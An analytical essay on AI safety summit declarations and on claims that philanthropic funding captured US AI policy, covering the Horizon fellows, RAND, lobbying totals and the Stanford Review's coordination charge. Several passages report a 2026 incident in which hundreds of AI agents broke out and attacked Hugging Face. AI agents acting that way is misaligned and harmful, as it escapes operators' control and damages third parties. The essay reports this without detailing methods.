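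The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados hosted with the United Nations in November 2026, showed that safety and access can share an agenda. It ended with calls to keep the most advanced models under human control and to give poorer countries shared pools of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted every country to be able to "build, test and use AI on its own terms." A country that can't test a model has to trust whoever sold it. For low-income countries, help with safety is a form of access. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites a World Bank count of six computer incident response teams in those countries, compared with 500 in high-income ones.

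The Bridgetown summit is imperfect evidence of what the same countries wanted in February, because in the meantime AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and other cyberattacks had alarmed governments. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that autumn's UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. Some of those leaders may have had little interest in catastrophic risk when they endorsed the New Delhi text.

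### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The United States declined to sign the summit statement in February 2025, and so did Britain, which started the series. If powerful participants had captured the forum by then, the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, should have been able to get a statement it could sign.

Their public reasons differed. The best guide to the American one is Vice President JD Vance's speech, in which he warned the other leaders against too much caution. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain wanted more attention to one kind of danger. A government spokesperson said that the statement didn't do enough to address harder questions about national security, and that it also lacked practical clarity on global governance.

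The same British government endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which weakens its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text is no clearer about global governance, and its passage on security is vague, so if those were Britain's real objections in Paris, it should have had them in New Delhi too. Its standards may have slipped, or refusing may have been easier in Paris because the United States was refusing too. British officials denied following Washington. Britain renamed its own institute three days after the Paris summit ended, but that is also open to either interpretation.

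The drafting dates suggest that the Americans didn't rewrite the Paris text at the last minute. Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that on February 4, six days before the summit opened, EU officials were preparing to approve a statement. On February 7 they circulated Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a version with only a small change to the title. France and India went ahead with their statement and accepted the loss of two signatures.

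So the refusals are evidence against the idea that the strongest country dictated the Paris agenda, but they don't rule out that it had influence afterward. India wanted a declaration with the widest possible support, and the United States had just shown that it was willing to withhold its own. The New Delhi text contains neither of the adjectives in the Paris title, and American officials endorsed it.

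The range of signatories might also explain the missing words, though it would explain the loss of "human rights" better than the loss of "safe", "risk" and "sustainable". A declaration meant for some 90 signatories, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, might omit anything that one of them could dislike. But China and Saudi Arabia accepted "safe", "risk" and "sustainable" at Bletchley, and China also signed the Paris statement. The United States had changed its position more than any other large country involved.

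### Drafts and sponsors

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft of the New Delhi declaration dated February 10, 2026, nine days before the leaders met. The draft is almost identical to the final version, which makes small corrections to grammar and spelling, and it also lacks the words "safe" and "risk". Any claim that companies or American officials removed these words at the summit therefore fails a hoop test.

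The cover note calls the draft "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. Comparing the two would be the best available test of whether American pressure or India's priorities shaped the text. If the earlier version referred to frontier risks and the reference disappeared after comments from Washington, that would be strong evidence of American pressure. If Indian officials never wrote such a passage, India's priorities would explain its absence, although the officials might still have been guessing what Washington would accept.

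The influence of money is harder to trace. The investment announced in Paris and New Delhi was for the hosts' economies and didn't pay for the summits, so it gave the hosts a motive to please investors but doesn't show that investors chose the program. To test whether they did, an investigator would need the sponsors' contracts, the list of speakers each sponsor proposed, and a record of any sessions the organizers rejected.

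### Where the safety commitments went

| Commitment | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A shared scientific understanding of frontier risks (Bletchley) | Kept, through the International AI Safety Report and its second edition in 2026 |
| Cooperation between safety institutes (Seoul) | Kept, in a network whose name no longer includes "safety" |
| Company safety frameworks (Seoul) | Partly kept: several companies had published one by the Paris summit, but the later declarations set up no check on them |
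| Further AI Safety Summits (Bletchley) | Dropped, when France and India renamed the series and changed its subject |
| Leaders' agreement on frontier risks (Bletchley) | Dropped from the New Delhi declaration, then taken up elsewhere |

The scientific and technical work continued, but leaders no longer had an occasion on which they had to discuss it in public. That loss matters because a report on a danger can't commit a government to act on it.

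Other meetings filled part of the gap during 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes a UN dialogue in Geneva that July on how to share AI's benefits without causing catastrophic harm. In November, Macron gathered governments and companies, which led to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The call aims at AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Its signatories want independent tests of advanced models for loss of control as well as malicious use, and developers promised ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

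Macron had also hosted the 2025 summit that disappointed Bengio and Amodei. His return to the subject after a summer of alarming incidents looks more like a response to evidence than a sign that he was controlled by an industry that wanted the subject dropped. However, only 18 heads of state and government had signed the new agreement by the Bridgetown meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, about a fifth of the number that endorsed the New Delhi text. The American treasury secretary took part in Macron's meeting, but Arab48 doesn't list the United States among the first six countries to sign. Work on catastrophic risk moved back to a smaller group, the arrangement that defenders of the later summits had set out to correct.

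### A departure from Bletchley, but capture not shown

The shift departed from the aims agreed at Bletchley, and the arrival of 61 new countries justifies only part of it. Adding access and skills was legitimate reprioritization, but removing every reference to risk was not, at least by the standards of expected harm and scientific judgment, because nobody offered evidence that the danger had shrunk. Someone who judges by priority for the excluded can defend the summits' new subjects, but should be unhappy with a declaration that turned them into voluntary, unfunded projects.

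Agenda capture has not been shown. The strongest suspicion is that India left out whatever might have kept the United States from signing. That would be influence by a stronger party, but a host is entitled to trade wording for support, and India had its own growth and access priorities before Paris. The earlier draft could considerably strengthen or weaken this suspicion.

The next summit will be in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) gives its two priorities as prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", so the plans again mention safety, a word missing from New Delhi. The Swiss government expects to spend about 6 million francs and will ask companies to help pay. To limit the cost, it has left out a meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra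 le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*, so any commitments will come from less senior officials. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that the government won't allow sponsors to exert undue influence. The government could let others check that promise by publishing each sponsor's contribution and the successive drafts of any declaration.

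## Worked example: claims that philanthropic funding captured AI policy

Many critics of the renamed institutes and the later summits suspect that somebody pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda, while others say that private money put it there in the first place. Politico made the best-known version of the charge about private money in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and time can do the most good. Many of the movement's members think preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best uses of both.

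The charge resembles Megan Ming Francis's account of movement capture, but it is harder to prove. Francis could read the NAACP's minutes to learn what its priorities had been before the Garland Fund intervened. Congress had no settled ranking of AI risks in 2022, so anyone who says Open Philanthropy changed its priorities has to estimate what Congress would have done without Open Philanthropy's funding.

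### The Horizon fellows

According to Politico, Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. By the autumn of 2023, it was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

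Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Both complaints are about procedure, so they would apply even if every fellow gave excellent advice.

The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian were more worried about the advice itself, which they feared would draw lawmakers away from the harms of systems already in use, such as bias and invasions of privacy. Venkatasubramanian said Congress gets "one shot" at a technology and then moves on, which is a reason to think its attention was limited. That forecast was too pessimistic, because members of Congress were still writing AI bills in 2026.

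Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had taken no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the program would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks. It also welcomed ideological diversity and said that candidates didn't need any particular worldview. Zwetsloot's reply may be accurate, since a program can invite people with one concern without rejecting the rest. Still, an invitation like that affects who applies, so the fellows were probably not a neutral sample of AI experts.

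Venkatasubramanian also called the arrangement "kind of hidden", which was only partly true. Horizon named its fellows and their offices on its website, which Politico used as a source. But Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from it. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, so the arrangement had a legal basis. The missing figures are still a fault by the standard of fair procedure, because people need to know who pays an adviser before they can decide how far to discount the advice.

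Any rule has to cover everyone who pays for staff. Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Stretton's rule would exclude those staff too.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

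The evidence of influence is stronger at RAND, a large think tank that advises the US government. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to research risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. That April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Politico describes as a well-known effective altruist, emailed several people a detailed proposal for licensing AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was not a RAND report, and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said that the document wasn't final and that the grants had no effect on its recommendations.

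President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with the Politico reporter behind these stories, describes how RAND staff shaped parts of the order while other employees raised concerns at an internal meeting about RAND's AI work. Liberty Nation, summarizing Politico's reporting, adds that the order's reporting requirements for AI systems nearly duplicated Open Philanthropy's priorities. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) said RAND had an "outsized role" in the drafting and noted that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed. A RAND spokesperson described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* that Matheny had no role in crafting the order. These accounts are compatible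 if Matheny's colleagues did the work.

RAND's admission makes it very likely that its staff influenced the order. It is much less clear that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND's staff. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so they already had the contacts and probably the opinions. The usual test is whether they held those opinions before the money came, but it gives no clear answer here because Matheny had earlier founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which launched in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. The foundation had been backing him for years, possibly because he already agreed with it.

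Biden's order doesn't fit well with the fear that attention to catastrophic risk displaced attention to broader harms, because it covered both. It had separate sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, and the Senate letter complained about "woke" safety standards as well as RAND. Biden's staff might have written stronger rules on discrimination without RAND's involvement, but only drafts from before and after RAND's recommendations could show that.

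### Opposite complaints from left and right

The 2023 critics thought Open Philanthropy's agenda would leave AI companies too free, because lawmakers would be busy with hypothetical disasters. Many later critics think it would restrict the companies too much. The Senate letter warned that Biden's order would discourage innovation, and the Trump administration argues that slowing down would let China win, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

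They also disagree about the movement's character. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a moral system that excuses great wealth. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar of the defense technology company Palantir compared the movement to Marxism.

The two sides share one complaint, that safety rules protect big companies from competition. Raji raised it about licensing, and the Senate letter raised it about Biden's order. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller developers. Even if this is true at first, it could change if smaller developers grow enough for the rules to apply to them.

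In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic took opposing positions on licensing, though someone who knew only about their ties to the funder would have expected them to agree. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners."

Opposite complaints from the left and right don't show that Open Philanthropy struck the right balance. It could have distorted the agenda in a way that harmed both victims of discrimination and companies with good products. But neither side can cite the other's conclusion as confirmation, because they are judging by different benchmarks.

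### The memo of September 2026

The administration turned on effective altruism after company leaders called for slower AI development in September 2026. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, the venture capitalist and Trump adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organizations for pushing tougher regulation. Later that month, a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the memo's author accused effective altruists of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built their network.

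News reports soon gave the memo more authority than it had. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it "a White House memo", but Curi and Caputo had reported that the author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House. The memo is evidence of what one ally wanted officials to believe, not of an official finding.

Some of the ties are real. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, and Dario and Karnofsky were once roommates. Daniela Amodei has said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology," and her brother has also denied being a member. Their denials are about what they call themselves, and neither those denials nor the marriage shows whether money influenced policy.

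Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that effective altruism is about more than AI, and that global health has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing inspired the movement, defended it in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, pointing out that Alan Turing had warned in the 1950s about machines that might eliminate their makers. The worry therefore predates the grants by some sixty years, though that doesn't show how prominent it would be today without them.

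### The Stanford Review's account of coordination

In October 2026 The Stanford Review published the most detailed version of the charge. It argued that effective altruists had planned a campaign to turn the summer's attack on Hugging Face into public support for slowing AI down. Its evidence is a sequence of events and a long list of connections between the people involved:

- On July 23, two days after what the Review gives as the date of disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced an AI bill. Both had received donations that the Review attributes to Anthropic.
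- On July 28, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits with links to effective altruism gave organizational support.
- On August 26, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their investigation of the attack. Some of its writers had worked for organizations that Coefficient Giving funds.
- About two weeks later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and on September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

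Several of these facts are weaker than they look. American law bars companies from donating to federal candidates, so donations listed under Anthropic's name must have come from its employees or a political committee. Obernolte introduced an amended version of a bill, so some version existed before the attack was public. The Review counts more than 1,200 agents in the breakout, while METR found that about 700 had joined the attack. Much of the case against individuals consists of accounts on a public internet forum, old jobs, former roommates and, in one instance, two ex-partners.

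Coxon's resignation is more suspicious. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his own statement, and three accounts reposted the statement within 15 minutes, although his account had no followers. It seems very likely that Coxon arranged the publicity in advance. The people who reposted him may have known the statement was coming, but they could also have read the interview and looked for his account. People who resign in protest often brief the press beforehand, so the timing is much stronger evidence of planning by Coxon than of planning by the whole movement.

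The Review presents no message in which a funder, a company or anyone else tells another person on the list what to do. It also has to explain why the campaign's most important event, the attack, was an accident at OpenAI that OpenAI disclosed. A movement that had worried about such accidents for years would likely respond quickly, with or without a plan.

### Anthropic shares and METR

A more specific worry is that the funders own part of a company their grants could help. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy, and Levine denied that funders or grantees were acting for financial gain.

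Moskovitz's pledge removes the motive of personal profit, but his foundation will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise, so it has some reason to prefer rules that Anthropic can accept. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, also sat on Anthropic's board. Levine said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company. Matheny, who received the RAND grants, joined the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its long-term mission, and RAND called him "financially disinterested" as well. But board members usually want their organization to succeed whether or not they own any of it.

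The concern about METR is that its investigation embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used to work at Coefficient Giving and is married to Paul Christiano, a former roommate of Dario Amodei. Readers can reasonably want METR to explain how it handled these connections. But they don't have to rely on METR for the central fact, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack a month earlier. OpenAI also had a say over the investigation, which gave METR a reason to go easy on it.

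The most helpful record would be a list of grant applications Coefficient Giving refused, because a list of accepted grants can't show a pattern of refusals. If it funded AI safety research but regularly turned down capable groups that opposed Anthropic's products or plans, its holdings would seem more likely to have influenced its grants.

### Comparing the money for the same year

Accounts of this dispute often compare several years of grants with one year of lobbying. The table uses only 2023 figures. The lobbying figures come from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, through a press article that the forum user Espiritdescali reposted.

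| Who paid | Amount in 2023 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft | More than $10 million each | Lobbying on all subjects |
| Information Technology Industry Council | $2.7 million | Lobbying for technology companies |
| Open Philanthropy | $15.5 million | Two grants to RAND, for AI and biosecurity |
| Mozilla Foundation | $120,000 | Lobbying by a civil society group |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $80,000 | Lobbying on AI safety |

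If each of the four companies spent exactly $10 million, they spent 500 times as much on lobbying as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Adding the RAND grants to the safety side reduces the ratio to about 2.6:

40 / (15.5 + 0.08) ≈ 2.6

Even that ratio may overstate the companies' AI lobbying relative to the grants, since the companies also lobbied about taxes, competition and much else. If less than about 39% of the $40 million concerned AI, the RAND grants were larger than the four companies' combined spending on AI lobbying. But the legal definition of lobbying covers only talks with staff about specific laws, so the companies' figures leave out other ways of winning influence.

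*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. Some of the aides were drafting the federal bill. Like a Horizon fellowship, the trip gave its sponsors access, although a fellow stays for a year and works for a senator.

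Raji thought that the people working on present harms were outmatched. That may well be right, but Mozilla's lobbying budget doesn't establish it, and neither does the size of large organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, which joined a 2023 briefing on AI and civil rights. The relevant figure is how much those organizations spent on AI.

The totals for safety philanthropy are also easy to exaggerate. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025, but that figure isn't limited to AI. If Robinson's claim about global health holds for those six, less than half of the money (under $625 million) went to AI. He has an interest in making the movement look broader, so the grantmakers' own grant lists would be a better guide.

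Political committees add money that is harder to trace. The Stanford Review reports that most of the Jobs and Democracy PAC's funds came from a nonprofit called Public First, which got most of its own money from Anthropic. American law doesn't require nonprofits like this to publish their donors, so election filings can list Public First without identifying its other donors. The same rule protects donors to nonprofits that campaign for lighter regulation. A fair comparison for the 2026 elections would have to cover committees on both sides over the same months and identify the donors behind each nonprofit.

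Some safety work doesn't depend on Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend told Semafor that he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation entirely himself (*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*). The same article describes another new group whose parent organization had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy, so a count of safety groups would overstate the number of separate donors behind them.

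### Whether policy followed the funders

If donors controlled American AI policy, it should have moved toward their positions as their spending continued. Biden's 2023 order moved in that direction, but licensing, which several people the donors funded had recommended, did not become law. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that soon after Trump took office in January 2025, he told officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI.

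White House officials had spent months preparing an order for extended government review of AI models. In May 2026, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it in a last-minute call, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal's reporters for *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, republished by Mint. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the Stanford Review's account, because it connects one person's action to a changed decision. In June, after the Mythos results, Trump signed a milder order for voluntary testing, which Klare reads as part of a more cautious policy.

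Policy therefore swung back and forth while the philanthropists kept giving. Elections, individual advisers and evidence about hacking explain the swings better than the grants do. The grants could still have prepared the arguments and the people that officials turned to when they became worried, and such influence wouldn't produce a steady series of policy victories.

The industry's lobbying record needs the same caution. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the companies' campaign successful because no bill to regulate AI had advanced. The number of organizations lobbying on AI had almost tripled in 2023, to 460. But Congress often fails to pass bills that nobody has lobbied against, so although the companies got what they wanted, their lobbying may not have been the cause.

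### Whether others held the same view

Scientists outside the funders' circle also took catastrophic risk seriously. In Field's survey, academics and people in industry both agreed on average that researchers should be concerned about it. The best-known public statement of this view, the one-sentence warning about extinction from May 2023, is less independent of the funders, because the Center for AI Safety organized it after receiving $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The grant helps explain why an organization was ready to collect signatures, but not why so many scientists were willing to sign.

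By September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Few of them can have received a grant, so direct funding is unlikely to explain their concern. Funders can still reach the public through the press, and the Washington Examiner's *effective altruism* page lists a November 2025 investigation into a media fellowship that technology donors paid for. But experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that a few articles have only a small effect. The attack on Hugging Face and warnings from company leaders had also been in the news for weeks, and may account for some of the concern.

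Support from Trump's own allies seems like good evidence of independence from philanthropic funders. More than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* questions that independence by tracing the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, and reports a claim that the safety movement hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover." Even if that claim is true, hiring a lobbyist to put a proposal in front of Bannon doesn't make him agree with it, and he had political reasons not to.

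### Expertise, selection and direction

The evidence suggests that the Horizon program was at least partly what it claimed to be, a way to give offices expertise they would otherwise lack. Both supporters and critics of the program told Politico that Washington had too few staff who understood technology. Some fellows also did work that had little to do with catastrophic risk. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research, and Senator Young's office said its fellow had only limited involvement in AI policy.

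Open Philanthropy also selected people who shared its concerns, and a funder that does this doesn't have to give them instructions. The 2022 document is direct evidence of this selection, and the unrestricted grants to RAND are consistent with it. *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* explains that Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion because his past work had impressed the foundation. He used the money for policy training and research. Giving him that discretion was nearly the reverse of what the Garland Fund's directors did in 1929, when they began designing projects themselves.

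Selection can still distort an agenda, as in the earlier arithmetic about researchers and grants. CSET is the clearest case for concern because it depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which added $42 million in 2021. CSET replied that it had complete discretion over its research and that some of its researchers concentrated on present harms. The best check would be to see whether those researchers kept their funding and were promoted at the same rate as the others.

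No published document shows Open Philanthropy directing a decision in Congress, the White House or RAND. Agenda capture is therefore unproven, although the evidence for selection is strong and RAND almost certainly influenced the 2023 order. Correspondence between Open Philanthropy and RAND from the spring of 2023 could change that conclusion, particularly if it showed that the foundation had asked for a licensing proposal before Alstott wrote one.

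### Offices with and without fellows

A map of ties shows who had the opportunity to influence whom, but not whether anyone used it. In a field this small, almost any two prominent people are connected somehow. The same map can also support contradictory stories. Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, and OpenAI and Asana shared a board member. In 2023, critics used these ties to suggest that Open Philanthropy's network would serve OpenAI. Three years later, the Stanford Review said much of the same network was behind a campaign that exploited a serious embarrassment for OpenAI.

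Showing an effect requires a comparison, and a preliminary one is possible in Congress. The table combines the senators Politico named as having Horizon fellows with those in Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), which lists the AAAS fellows.

| | AAAS fellow | No AAAS fellow listed |
|---|---|---|
| **Horizon fellow** | Heinrich, Rounds | Young, Blumenthal |
| **No Horizon fellow named** | Cassidy, Kelly, Wyden | Hawley |

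Josh Hawley is included because he wrote the licensing framework with Blumenthal. He had no named Horizon fellow of his own, but he was working with an office that did, so he isn't a clean comparison. Heinrich and Rounds aren't either, since each had fellows from both programs. The sample is also tiny. If every office had an even chance of becoming more interested in catastrophic risk in 2023 regardless of its fellows, all four offices with Horizon fellows would do so one time in 16.

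Offices that want an AI fellow are probably more interested in AI to begin with. A better comparison group would be offices that asked for a Horizon fellow and narrowly missed getting one, for example because the candidate took another job. Researchers could then count each office's bills, letters and hearing questions on both kinds of risk. Suppose they found these yearly averages:

| | Catastrophic risk, before → after | Broader harms, before → after |
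|---|---|---|
| Offices that got a fellow | 2 → 6 | 4 → 6 |
| Offices that narrowly missed | 2 → 5 | 4 → 7 |

In this invented case, offices with fellows tripled their work on catastrophic risk, but most of that increase would have happened without the fellows, who added one item a year. The fellows also displaced one item on broader harms, although work on those harms grew in offices with and without fellows. These results would support both the 2023 critics' claim that fellows displaced other work and Horizon's claim that it hadn't taken over any office's agenda. A real comparison could start with several years of fellows and a few dozen offices, and Horizon already has the list of offices that asked for fellows.
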